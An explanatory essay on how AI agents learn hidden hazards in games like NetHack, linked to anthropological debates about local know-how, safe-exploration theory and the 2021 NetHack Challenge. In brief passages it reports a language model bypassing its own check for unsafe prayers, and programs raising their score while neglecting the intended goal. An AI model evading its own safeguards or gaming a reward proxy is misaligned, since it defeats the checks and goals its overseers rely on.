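# AI agents in unfamiliar games with hidden hazards, and what they show about learning local know-how from scratch

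## What games with hidden hazards are meant to test

Some games kill players with dangers they cannot see or easily guess beforehand. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a well-known example. It can take years to master, and people who become good at it have often read what earlier players wrote. Researchers now put AI agents into games like this, sometimes with written advice and sometimes without, and record how far the agents get before they die.

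The results measure the agents' ability, and they also bear on a debate in anthropology about whether a capable newcomer can work out how to survive in a strange place or has to learn it from the people who already live there. Those people have *local know-how*, which is practical knowledge of how to survive in one particular environment, usually built up by many people over a long time. A *hidden hazard* is a danger that someone without this know-how is unlikely to anticipate.

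### The lost explorers

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) argues that newcomers have to learn from others. One of his examples is Robert Burke and William Wills's expedition across the Australian interior in 1860 and 1861. On the return journey, they and their companion John King ran out of food at Cooper's Creek. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, and they gave the explorers fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, Burke then drove the Yandruwandha away by firing his pistol. The three men began gathering nardoo and making the cakes themselves.

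Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful. The explorers' method evidently failed to do this, and the medical review *Wernicke's encephalopathy* reports a conjecture that they soaked the plant too briefly. The review adds that cooking destroys most thiaminases but that the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, so cooking, the obvious precaution, may have done little.

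In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills recorded his decline almost daily through June 1861. On 12 June he thought he was digesting the nardoo better, though his legs were weaker. On 15 June he resolved to eat less of it and chew tobacco. On 20 June, when the three men had four to five pounds a day between them, he wrote, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all". It would not agree with him in any form, yet King seemed to do fairly well on it, which must have made the problem harder to diagnose. Wills observed carefully and tried changes, but he had only a few weeks to find the right one. He and Burke died around the end of the month. King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Cold, exhaustion and perhaps scurvy also weakened the men, so nardoo alone may not explain the deaths.

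The harm is slower with manioc, or cassava, a starchy root that feeds much of the tropics. Bitter varieties release cyanide. In a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone removes or reduces the bitter taste and prevents the immediate sickness, so a cook who tried dropping the other steps would conclude that she had found a better recipe. Her family would fall ill years or decades later, with goitres, nerve damage or paralysed legs. Henrich calls such steps causally opaque, meaning that a person who carries them out cannot readily infer what they are for.

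Parts of cassava processing are easier to understand. According to Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the difficulty lies in the last stages, when most of the poison and the bitterness have already gone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* says the remaining poison is too faint to taste but can still do serious harm over the long term. Doctors have also had trouble recognising the danger. The BBC reports that in Mozambique in 1981, the physician Hans Rosling saw more and more patients with paralysed legs and considered polio and chemical weapons before a colleague, the epidemiologist Julie Cliff, traced the illness to cassava that hungry people had not processed for long enough.

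Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argued in *The cultural niche* that no individual is nearly clever enough to learn alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. They disagreed with John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who credit human success in so many climates largely to "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect on the spot. Their evidence includes what they call the lost European explorer experiment. In 1846, Sir John Franklin's well-equipped expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and every man died. The Netsilik people had lived there for almost a millennium. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived.

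Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) argues that if some clever local had simply reasoned the techniques out, clever European explorers should have been able to do the same. This argument better supports a claim about what people can work out in the time they have, while cold and hungry, than one about what reasoning could ever achieve. Franklin and Amundsen also differed in many ways besides their willingness to learn from the Netsilik. In a game, by contrast, an experimenter can send the same player into the same kind of world many times and change only the advice.

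### Three kinds of hidden hazard

Hidden hazards are hard to learn about for different reasons. Some are *rare*, so even a player with long experience may never have met them. NetHack has many rare hazards because it is so large. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which presented the version of the game that AI researchers use, lists over 450 items and 580 monster types. The game also generates new levels each time it is played, so a player will hardly ever face exactly the same situation twice. One item is a potion that paralyses whoever drinks it. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games, mentions that a player might identify this potion by drinking it, which is dangerous when a monster is in the next square.

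A hazard is *delayed* if the harm comes long after the mistake. The clearest example in NetHack is starvation. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) explains that players must keep searching the dungeon for food that is safe to eat. A player who hurries past food early on may notice nothing wrong until much later. Because a winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, the mistake and the death may be thousands of steps apart, with many unrelated actions in between. Researchers call the problem of finding the responsible action *credit assignment*.

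A hazard is *unintuitive* if a player relying on common sense would think the fatal action was wise, or at least harmless. In NetHack, a cautious player might climb the up staircase on the first level to get away from trouble, but this ends the game at once. A character can also choke to death from eating too much, which is unexpected in a game where characters can starve.

One hazard can belong to more than one of these groups. Nardoo was delayed and unintuitive, since the men felt full while they wasted away, and so is the cyanide in bitter manioc. Neither hazard was rare, because people ate both foods regularly. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More lives help with a rare hazard, and a longer memory helps with a delayed one. A player facing an unintuitive hazard may need to be willing to follow advice that seems pointless.

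### Agents, harnesses and deaths

Much of the evidence comes from two very different kinds of program. One kind is trained by *reinforcement learning*. It usually starts with no knowledge of the game and acts more or less at random. When something good happens, such as reaching a new level, it receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. Paglieri and colleagues note that programs that start from nothing have particular trouble with NetHack, where rewards are sparse, games are extremely long and chance plays a large part.

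A *language-model agent* is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that plays by repeatedly reading a description of the game state and choosing an action. In BALROG, the model first receives a short account of the game and a list of permitted actions. It then receives a description of its surroundings, such as a wall five steps ahead, and responds with one action in words. The software carries out the action and returns a new description. The model itself does not change during play, so anything it learns has to be in the text it reads next.

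The *harness*, the software around the model, controls that text and determines what else the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it may use. Every score therefore measures the model and the harness together. In the 2024 tests, BALROG's harness kept a history of only 16 observations, so no model, however good its reasoning, could have connected a death to a mistake a thousand moves earlier.

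Many of these games also have *permadeath*, a rule under which the player permanently loses a character that dies and starts again in a new world. In NetHack the new world has new levels, so the old map no longer helps, but knowing about the staircase still does. Permadeath therefore wipes out nearly everything except know-how, if the player can retain it. A person remembers what they learned, and a reinforcement-learning program retains its lessons through training, in which it can die many times. A language-model agent starts each life with only what it had at the start of the last one, unless the harness passes on notes.

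Winning NetHack, which players call *ascension*, requires fetching an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 levels and escaping with it. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* reports that only about 0.96 per cent of games on one public server ended that way in January 2024, so a measure that counted only wins would give nearly every agent zero. Paglieri and colleagues devised a finer measure, *BALROG progression*, which uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player was to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. The starting point counts as 0 per cent and ascension as 100, and a run receives the higher of its dungeon-level and experience-level figures. A low score therefore means that few people have won from the position the agent reached. Where an agent can practise, it is also useful to measure its *learning gain*, which is how much better it scores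 after practice than without it.

### Four kinds of access to a guide

Unlike Franklin's men, King and Amundsen had local people to learn from. With an AI agent, it is harder to separate learning with help from learning without it. A *guide* is any text written by people that tells a player how the game works or how to survive it: a manual, a wiki, a hint booklet, a strategy guide or the source code. An agent can relate to a guide in four ways.

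- The model may already hold the guide as *trained-in knowledge*, because the text, or discussion of it, was part of what the model learned from before it played.
- The harness may put the guide in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.
- The agent may look the guide up while playing, through a search tool or a file.
- The agent may have none of these and learn the game *from scratch*, only by playing it.

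Experimenters can easily overlook what a model knows from training, because nobody has to supply it. Paglieri and colleagues tested seven models for such knowledge with five questions about NetHack, including what happens to a player who eats rotten food or climbs the stairs on level 1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered all five correctly and recognised each time what a player should avoid. When it played, it still ate rotten food and climbed out of the dungeon. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing" gap. Other models knew less. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, correctly answered only the question about praying to an angry god. An experimenter therefore has to check separately what a particular model knows and whether it acts on that knowledge.

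Putting the guide in the prompt settles the first of these points but not the other. Some models in the same tests died from overeating although the prompt advised against it. Prompts also vary greatly in how much help they give. BALROG's prompt for NetHack is mostly a one-line description of each action and a few tips, far less than a wiki contains. Showing the model a recorded human game was impractical at the time because one game could take more than 700,000 tokens, the word-pieces in which models read text.

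Looking things up is closer to what people do. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which presents a large collection of recorded NetHack games, describes players as often relying on outside sources such as the NetHack Wiki. But an agent must suspect that it is missing something before it looks anything up. A strange potion gives it a reason to open the wiki, but a staircase or a second helping of food does not. For unintuitive hazards, a guide that the agent reads in full would probably help more than one it can consult when it chooses.

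Playing from scratch is closest to the position of Burke and Wills once their hosts had gone. A reinforcement-learning program that starts with a blank network plays this way. A language model whose training text covers NetHack cannot, even without the wiki in its prompt. Testing it from scratch requires a game newer than its training text, or a familiar game with changed rules. Even then, it has general knowledge of doors, keys and fire, much as the explorers had general knowledge of cooking. Hand-written bots, in which programmers spell out what to do in each situation, contain their makers' know-how, so their scores belong with those of agents that have a guide.

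The conditions can also combine, so comparing scores with and without a guide may mislead. A model may do equally well with and without the NetHack Wiki in its prompt because it already knew the contents, or because it failed to use them in both cases. Either way, the result doesn't show whether the model could have managed without inherited know-how. A high score from an agent with no guide and no trained-in knowledge would be better evidence against Henrich's claim. How much better depends on how many times the agent died before reaching that score, since Burke and Wills could not try again after a fatal mistake.

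## How many deaths it takes to learn a hazard alone

A player who learns a game from scratch usually finds out that something is fatal by dying from it. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how many lives this takes. The number is large if the hazard is rare, and it grows if the harm comes long after the mistake or only some of the time.

### Meeting the hazard

Suppose that a hazard kills a player with probability p in each life, and that each life is independent of the others. The chance of not dying of it is 1 − p in one life and (1 − p)ⁿ in n lives. If p is 1 per cent, a player will die of the hazard once in 100 lives on average. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so more than a third of players would get through 100 lives without dying of it. A player needs 299 lives to have a 95 per cent chance of dying of it.

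| Chance that the hazard kills in one life | Lives for a 50% chance of meeting it | Lives for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The probability p includes the chance of reaching the hazard. If a monster on the tenth level kills one visitor in ten, and only one life in ten reaches that level, then p is 1 per cent. Beginners who keep dying on the second level learn nothing about the tenth, so they need more lives than a skilled player to discover the same danger.

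An agent can discover all the hazards in a large game over the same series of lives. If 50 hazards each kill it in 1 per cent of lives, it needs about 690 lives for a 95 per cent chance of dying from every hazard at least once. Roughly half of those lives would end in death from one of these hazards.

A clean record proves little. By the same formula, if a hazard kills in 3 per cent of lives, a player would still go 100 lives in a row without dying from it about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this, the *rule of three*, which says that if something has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot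 studies* recommends a formula that works at other confidence levels. At 99 per cent, the limit after 100 lives without a death from the hazard is about 4.5 per cent.

The length of each trial also matters. When a drug is said to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients were studied and for how long. Similarly, a hundred short games of NetHack without a death from hunger would be almost no evidence about the risk of starving.

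### Finding the cause of a delayed death

If a character dies the moment it touches something, the player may need only one death to learn that the thing is deadly. If the death is delayed, the player knows that something was fatal but not what. Suppose the player took 64 different actions that could have caused the death, and exactly one of them always kills.

A slow way to find the fatal action among 64 suspects is to do one in each life and avoid the rest. This can take 63 lives, since if 63 actions are harmless, the remaining one must be the cause. Doing half of them in one life is much faster. If the player dies, the cause is among those 32, and if not, it is among the 32 left out. The next life halves the list again, to 16, and the sixth leaves a single action. Each extra life doubles the number of suspects the player can handle, so 1,024 would take ten lives.

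Halving uses fewer lives than testing one action at a time, but it doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths. About half of its tests will be fatal, so a player should expect three deaths in the six lives. Testing one action at a time causes at most one death, but only after a great many uneventful lives. Halving is clearly better for a player who can start again.

Each test also has to last until the harm would have appeared. If a food takes ten years to cripple the people who eat it, as badly prepared manioc can, six tests in a row take sixty years. Six people testing at the same time could finish in ten. They would number the 64 suspects from 0 to 63, write each number as six binary digits, and assign each person one digit position. Each person then eats only the foods whose number has a 1 in that position. The harmful food's number has a 1 in the position of each person who falls ill and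 a 0 in the others. This works only if they plan the tests together and compare the results.

Halving also requires that the player remember all 64 actions and be able to survive without half of them, and that only one action be to blame. If two actions are fatal only in combination, the player has 2,016 possible pairs to tell apart, which would take at least eleven lives. A player who assumed a single cause would draw the wrong conclusion from any test that included only one of the two.

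### What chance does to the search

If the fatal action kills only some of the time, surviving a test does not prove that the actions in it are safe. Suppose it kills half the time. A player testing one action at a time could try each five times, which gives a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fatal one but raises the maximum from 63 lives to 315. A player using halving could repeat each test up to seven times, stopping at the first death. This keeps the overall chance of a mistake below 5 per cent but raises the maximum from six lives to 42.

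Test results can also mislead in either direction. For example, an unrelated monster may kill the player during a harmless test. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a simple remedy, repeating every test and accepting the majority result. If one result in ten is wrong, five repeats of each halving test give about a 95 per cent chance of finding the cause. Testing one action at a time takes about nine repeats of each to reach the same chance, because more tests create more chances for error.

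| Method, with 64 suspects | Cause always kills | Cause kills half the time | One result in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 6 lives | up to 42 | 30 |
| One action at a time | up to 63 | up to 315 | up to 567 |

Better methods lose fewer lives to repeated tests. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), the best ones need about log₂ n / (1 − H(e)) tests on average to search a long list of n suspects. Here e is the chance that a result is wrong, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) measures the uncertainty this adds. With 64 suspects and one wrong result in ten, the formula gives about 11 lives. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers searches in which one kind of error is more likely than the other, and its formula gives about 19 lives for a cause that kills half the time. Both figures are a little too low for a list as short as 64.

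If the cause kills only one time in a hundred, the second formula gives more than 1,100 lives. Rarity is therefore a much bigger obstacle than delay for a good experimenter. Having sixteen times as many suspects adds only four lives to the search if the cause always kills, but a cause that kills a hundredth as often takes nearly two hundred times as many lives to find.

### What better reasoning can save

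A good reasoner who realises that a wasting illness is more likely to come from food than from walking might cut the list of 64 actions to eight, and halving would then take three lives. But this only helps if the real cause is still on the list, and an unintuitive hazard is the kind that someone relying on common sense would cross off. Analogy has the same weakness. The explorers knew that cooking makes many foods safe, and this probably made them less suspicious of nardoo.

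Learners who watch other people need to die even fewer times themselves. They learn as much from another person's death as from their own, provided they saw what that person did beforehand.

Small tests, such as nibbling a strange plant, can replace deaths if a small dose gives a warning and does no lasting harm. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, worked out when this fails. In one example, a machine is either healthy or worn, and the operator has only a noisy sensor to tell which. Running the machine hard earns more, but if it is worn, hard running uses up a limited reserve. A gentler test uses less of the reserve but provides proportionally less evidence, so there is a fixed limit to the evidence the operator can safely collect, however long they test. Saligrama also shows that an operator can learn safely if a test is informative, can be repeated indefinitely and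 always returns the system to a state from which it can continue. Badly processed manioc does not meet this requirement because its effects build up.

Sometimes an agent has no evidence to reason from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess. Few real choices offer so little information, but a hazard that kills without warning comes close for someone who has never seen or heard of anything like it.

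### An agent that tries everything

All these figures depend on the player getting another life. Researchers who train agents usually assume this too, which can make a dangerous habit look good. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the average over many runs can differ from what happens over time in a single run. A shortcut that kills 1 per cent of the time might improve a player's average score over many short games, but a player who tried to take it 100 times in one life would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

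*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a much more general result about agents that have only one life. An *asymptotically optimal* agent may start with no idea what world it is in, but in any world that a computer could simulate, its prospects approach the best possible from its current position. If the real world contains no "heaven" (a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever), such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has permanently lost any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing most of its power to act.

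The proof begins with an agent that has tried some sequence of actions 1,000 times and stopped. In some conceivable world, identical to the real one so far, the next attempt would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every conceivable world must therefore try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt, even if the sequence might destroy the agent. If each attempt is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for meeting a hazard, but here the number of attempts is unlimited, so the chance of survival falls to zero.

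The theorem's weak point is that it assumes an agent must do well in every computable world, which no sensible player tries to do. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable possibility by its probability, may stop exploring. In their example, an agent chooses between a steady reward of 0.5 and an action that yields nothing now but might start to yield 1 at some unknown date. Early on, the agent should try the uncertain action once. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is below 1 per cent, and the agent does better to give up. The theorem also puts no limit on how long an agent might survive before it is destroyed. It is therefore an argument against unlimited curiosity rather than against intelligence. The theorem does not apply to an agent cautious enough to leave some things untried, but that agent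 will not know what it has missed.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for guidance less and less often. They compare this to parenting, in which children may risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, where the mentor knew how to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor, and more than three agents that explored for themselves and kept exploring until they fell into traps.

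In a follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent wary of anything unprecedented. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a huge loss as possible too. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its prospects look poor. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent will never cause a catastrophe that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. However, no computer could run the agent exactly, and the agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

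### When asking a mentor is enough

Access to a mentor doesn't remove the problem if the agent can ask only a few questions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces a long series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole series is the product of these chances. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the series gets longer, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

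The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, the agent will take about 450,000 wrong actions and have roughly one chance in 77,000 of surviving. A game with thousands of unrelated hazards would be similar, since learning about potions does not help with staircases.

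The same paper also has a positive result for mentors who follow a rule from a known family, provided the family is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent compares the possible rules with the mentor's past answers and usually follows one that fits well. It asks for help if the current situation is too unlike those in which the mentor chose the action that the rule gives. Plaut and colleagues proved that, over a long enough series of situations, this agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor and asks about an ever smaller share of them.

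Their proof assumes what they call *local generalization*, which means that advice that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Hidden hazards often break this assumption. In NetHack, the up staircases on levels 1 and 2 look the same, but only climbing the one on level 1 ends the game. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with spots on an X-ray, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot is larger than 3 millimetres. They answer that a better description would treat spots just below and just above that size as very different. That is true, but someone has to know about the jump to write that description.

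The mentor also has to answer many questions. The 2025 paper extended the result to agents that have to earn rewards as well as survive, and it reduced the number of questions. Even so, if we ignore constant factors, an agent that describes each situation by ten numbers would ask about 530,000 questions in a million steps, and one that uses a single number would ask about 32,000. The researchers acknowledge that the agent must also measure similarity perfectly, see everything relevant about its situation and know the family of rules in advance. It also learns nothing from near misses, such as severe but nonfatal food poisoning. They expect some initial data to greatly reduce the number of questions, and a written guide might do the same.

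Safeguards can also depend on outside knowledge. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test of agents that learn without restarts, includes a "Reversibility Shield" that estimates whether an agent could return to its starting conditions after each action and overrides actions that look irreversible. The researchers trained the shield with an "oracle" that labels the states from which there is no return, so the agent did not have to discover all the traps.

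An agent without a mentor or labels can still refuse to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves that an agent can learn safely if it can always abstain without penalty and if enough of the situations it meets resemble one it already handles well. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee good results, because acting may be disastrous and abstaining teaches the agent nothing.

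Caution can also reduce performance in a world that is mostly safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared agents in a simple gambling game that sometimes contained a trap. When only 1 per cent of games were risky, an agent that guarded against the worst case did substantially worse than ordinary learners. In many survival games, abstaining is also dangerous. A NetHack player who refuses all unfamiliar food may starve, and Burke and Wills had little to eat but nardoo.

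## NetHack: hand-written bots and trained networks

NetHack draws its dungeon in text characters, with an @ for the player's character, letters for most monsters and a % for food. Nothing moves until the player presses a key. The player chooses one of 13 roles, including the hardy Valkyrie and the Tourist, who starts with a camera and some darts. After escaping from the dungeon with the amulet, the character must still carry it through five more levels and offer it to a god.

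Much of the difficulty comes from how items and hazards interact. *The NetHack Learning Environment* gives the example of Medusa's island. The water around it may contain a kraken, which drowns people, but greased armour stops it from getting a grip. If the can of grease is cursed, though, the grease goes on the character's hands and they drop their weapon. On the island, Medusa's gaze turns a character to stone unless they have covered their eyes, for instance with a towel. A newcomer who knows the Greek myth might think of covering their eyes or holding up a mirror, which also works, but hardly anyone would think of the grease.

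### What a newcomer could guess

The cockatrice is a small monster that appears as the letter c. According to the NetHack Wiki's *Cockatrice*, anyone who touches one with bare skin, alive or dead, turns to stone at once. A blind character without gloves can die by walking onto a corpse's square, because blind characters feel the floor with their hands. Players in gloves sometimes wield the corpse as a weapon, since it petrifies most monsters, but falling into a pit while holding it is fatal even with gloves on.

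A live cockatrice can also kill slowly. Each time it touches a character, it has a one in three chance of hissing, and one hiss in ten starts turning the character to stone. About one touch in 30 is therefore fatal unless the character is cured in time, for example by eating a lizard's corpse or something acidic. During a new moon, which the game works out from the computer's calendar, every hiss starts turning the character to stone.

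The game gives some warning. Its encyclopedia entry on the cockatrice includes the legend that touching even a dead one can kill. But the entry also describes a deadly glance, which the game's monster lacks, and names only the weasel as a match for the creature. The Oracle, a character who sells advice somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, may mention the lizard. A careful newcomer could therefore learn to keep away and, with luck, hear of the cure, but the pit and the moon are much harder to foresee.

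Corpses are the steadiest source of food in NetHack. Most players would guess that old ones are dangerous, but the exact rule, which the NetHack Wiki's *Corpse/ko* explains, is less obvious. When a character eats a corpse, the game divides its age in turns by a random number from 10 to 29. If the result is 6 or more, the character will die of food poisoning 10 to 19 turns later unless they find a cure. An ordinary corpse therefore never causes food poisoning in its first 59 turns, causes it half the time at 115 turns, and always causes it from 174 turns. At 80 turns the risk is one in five, so a player who eats three such corpses has about an even chance of surviving them all and concluding that they are safe.

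Inside knowledge also helps with other parts of the rule. Lizard and lichen corpses never go bad. A zombie's corpse counts as 100 turns old as soon as it appears, and according to the NetHack Wiki's *Sickness*, eating one immediately carries a 40 per cent risk of food poisoning. A newcomer could learn something by watching their pet, since most pets refuse old corpses and, unless they resist poison, poisonous ones. But a pet will also eat a bat corpse, which would stun a human, or a corpse of the player's own race. For most characters, eating their own race counts as cannibalism and lowers their luck by two to five points.

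Bad luck matters because it makes prayer unsafe. A god can cure food poisoning, feed a starving character or heal a dying one, but only if the character doesn't pray too often. The NetHack Wiki's *Prayer* describes a hidden counter that falls by one each turn. Prayer is safe once the counter reaches zero, or once it falls to 200 if the character is in serious trouble. For a new character this usually means waiting until turn 301, or turn 101 in serious trouble. Praying too soon angers the god, who punishes the character and may kill them.

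A newcomer to NetHack might guess that the gods dislike frequent prayer. But a player who prays on turn 50 and dies may conclude that prayer itself is dangerous, when the same prayer on turn 110 would probably have saved them. Knowing when prayer is safe isn't always enough. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 died after bypassing its own check for unsafe prayers.

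Guides to NetHack can go out of date. The NetHack DevTeam (2026) released version 5.0.0 in May 2026. The wiki's pages on corpses and sickness were written for older versions and carry notices that they may need updating. The main tests of 2020 and 2021 used version 3.6.6.

### Two bots that won

The first program to win NetHack was BotHack, on 25 January 2015, according to the NetHack Wiki's *Bot*. Its programmer, krajj7, kept a log of the work in *BotHack*. In April 2014 an early version ran around the first level until it was starving, then prayed for food until its god killed it. Over the next few months krajj7 added information about every monster, adapted from an earlier bot called Saiph, and about nearly every item, much of it from another bot called TAEB. By October the program tracked which corpses were fresh, and in November it could deal with floating eyes, which never attack but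 paralyse anyone who hits them by hand.

At the end of 2014 the bot fairly regularly reached the castle, deep in the dungeon, but it had not won. Then krajj7 added *pudding farming*. A black pudding splits in two when hit with an iron weapon, so a patient player can breed puddings and kill them for experience and items. The bot won on the day krajj7 recorded this addition. NetHack's developers later changed the game to stop the trick.

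BotHack therefore owed as much to accumulated know-how as to one programmer's skill. Its facts about monsters and items came partly from earlier bots, and human players had farmed puddings before it did. In June 2015, slightly modified versions won with a Samurai and a Knight, so the first win was not just luck.

SWAGGINZZZ, which won in 2019, worked completely differently. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who knows the starting value, or seed, can calculate every number that follows. NetHack had about 4.3 billion possible seeds. pellsson explains in *SWAGGINZZZ* that the team calculated what a Tourist character would be carrying under each seed and stored the results in a table of about 100 GB. When they started a game on a public server, they looked up their Tourist's belongings in the table, found the seed and ran an identical game on their own computers.

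A person played the first six minutes, looking for a fountain beside a wall. The bot then played the rest in phases, such as getting one wish from the fountain. It tried each phase in the private copy first. If the character died or the attempt failed, the bot went back, moved the random numbers on by one and tried again. In the real game, it could move them on by walking into the wall, which used up a random number but no game time. The character won after 7 minutes and 15 seconds, in 2,087 turns.

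The public record shows a single life, but the bot could die in the copy as often as it needed to. It still depended on people who knew the game well enough to decide which wishes to make and where to go. Even with control over the random numbers, pellsson found it extremely complicated to write a bot that would win almost every time. *The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that this manipulation no longer works in newer versions.

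### Networks that started from nothing

*The NetHack Learning Environment* connected the unchanged game to reinforcement learning software. In the main test, a neural network began with no knowledge of NetHack and received a reward whenever its in-game score rose, which happened mostly when it killed monsters or reached deeper levels. It saw the map and the character's condition, and it could move, kick, search and eat. The researchers trained networks for a billion steps on each of four characters.

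The trained networks averaged 748 points as the Monk, 573 as the Valkyrie, 314 as the Wizard and 11 as the Tourist. An extra reward for encountering unfamiliar situations raised the Tourist's average to 219 but helped the Monk very little. Monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. In a separate task that rewarded only finding the Oracle, the networks failed completely, apart from one Valkyrie run that succeeded by luck.

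Starvation and traps became less common causes of death during training, most likely because characters that went deeper died in fights first. The networks quickly learned to avoid rotten corpses, but food poisoning became prominent again towards the end of training. The researchers don't explain why, but perhaps characters that lived longer had to take more chances with food.

The researchers counted 863,918,816 simulated deaths over the whole project, spread across many separate networks that did not share what they learned. A single learner with that many deaths would, on average, have been killed eight or nine times by a hazard that kills only once in 100 million lives.

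### The 2021 challenge

Hand-written bots and trained networks competed against each other in a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. Anyone could enter either kind of program, and it had to play whatever role the game assigned it. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. In the final round, they ran up to three versions of each finalist for 4,096 games each.

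The competition attracted 483 registered entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. No program came close to winning the game. AutoAscend, a set of hand-written rules, did best, with a median score of 5,300. Rule-based programs also took second and third place. AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of RAPH, which won the prize for neural entries although much of it was also hand-written. AutoAscend's best single game scored five times as high as RAPH's.

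AutoAscend was still weak by human standards. The average winning human game scores 6.98 million points, more than 1,300 times AutoAscend's median score. The bot did much better with strong characters such as Valkyries, about one in 20 of which scored more than 30,000.

Score is also an imperfect measure of survival. Some entrants kept weak characters on the top levels, where monsters are less dangerous, and many of these characters probably ran out of food and starved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses NetHack as an example of how programs can raise the score they are trained on while neglecting the goal it was supposed to represent. Some expert players win while keeping their score low. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains a language-model agent on NetHack's score, therefore also reports BALROG progression.

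### Why the rules won

The simplest explanation is that AutoAscend's rules contained what players already knew. Its programmers calculated damage in fights from the game's source code and the wiki. They told it not to hit floating eyes by hand and how to identify items from shop prices. For food, they used three rules:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses until the character is full.
- If there are none, eat food from the pack once the character is hungry.
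- If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The hand-written bots' rules deal with starvation, rotten corpses and praying too often. A network trained from scratch would have to learn about each danger by having its character die from it.

Hambro and colleagues suggest further reasons. A programmer can write a plan that lasts for hundreds of steps, such as finding a particular town, and can have the program store anything that may matter later. Networks had trouble discovering such plans and working out which actions led to later rewards. AutoAscend's memory and structure may therefore explain part of its advantage, and they would have helped even in a game that nobody had written about.

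Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. The team from Kakao Brain, a Korean AI company, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, equivalent to 100,000 games of 100,000 steps each. Its entry scored below RAPH, which used hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing items, and a network that learned only to fight. This suggests the hand-written parts helped. But RAPH also contained a good deal of expert knowledge and finished far behind AutoAscend, so the quality of the rules or of the fighting must have mattered too.

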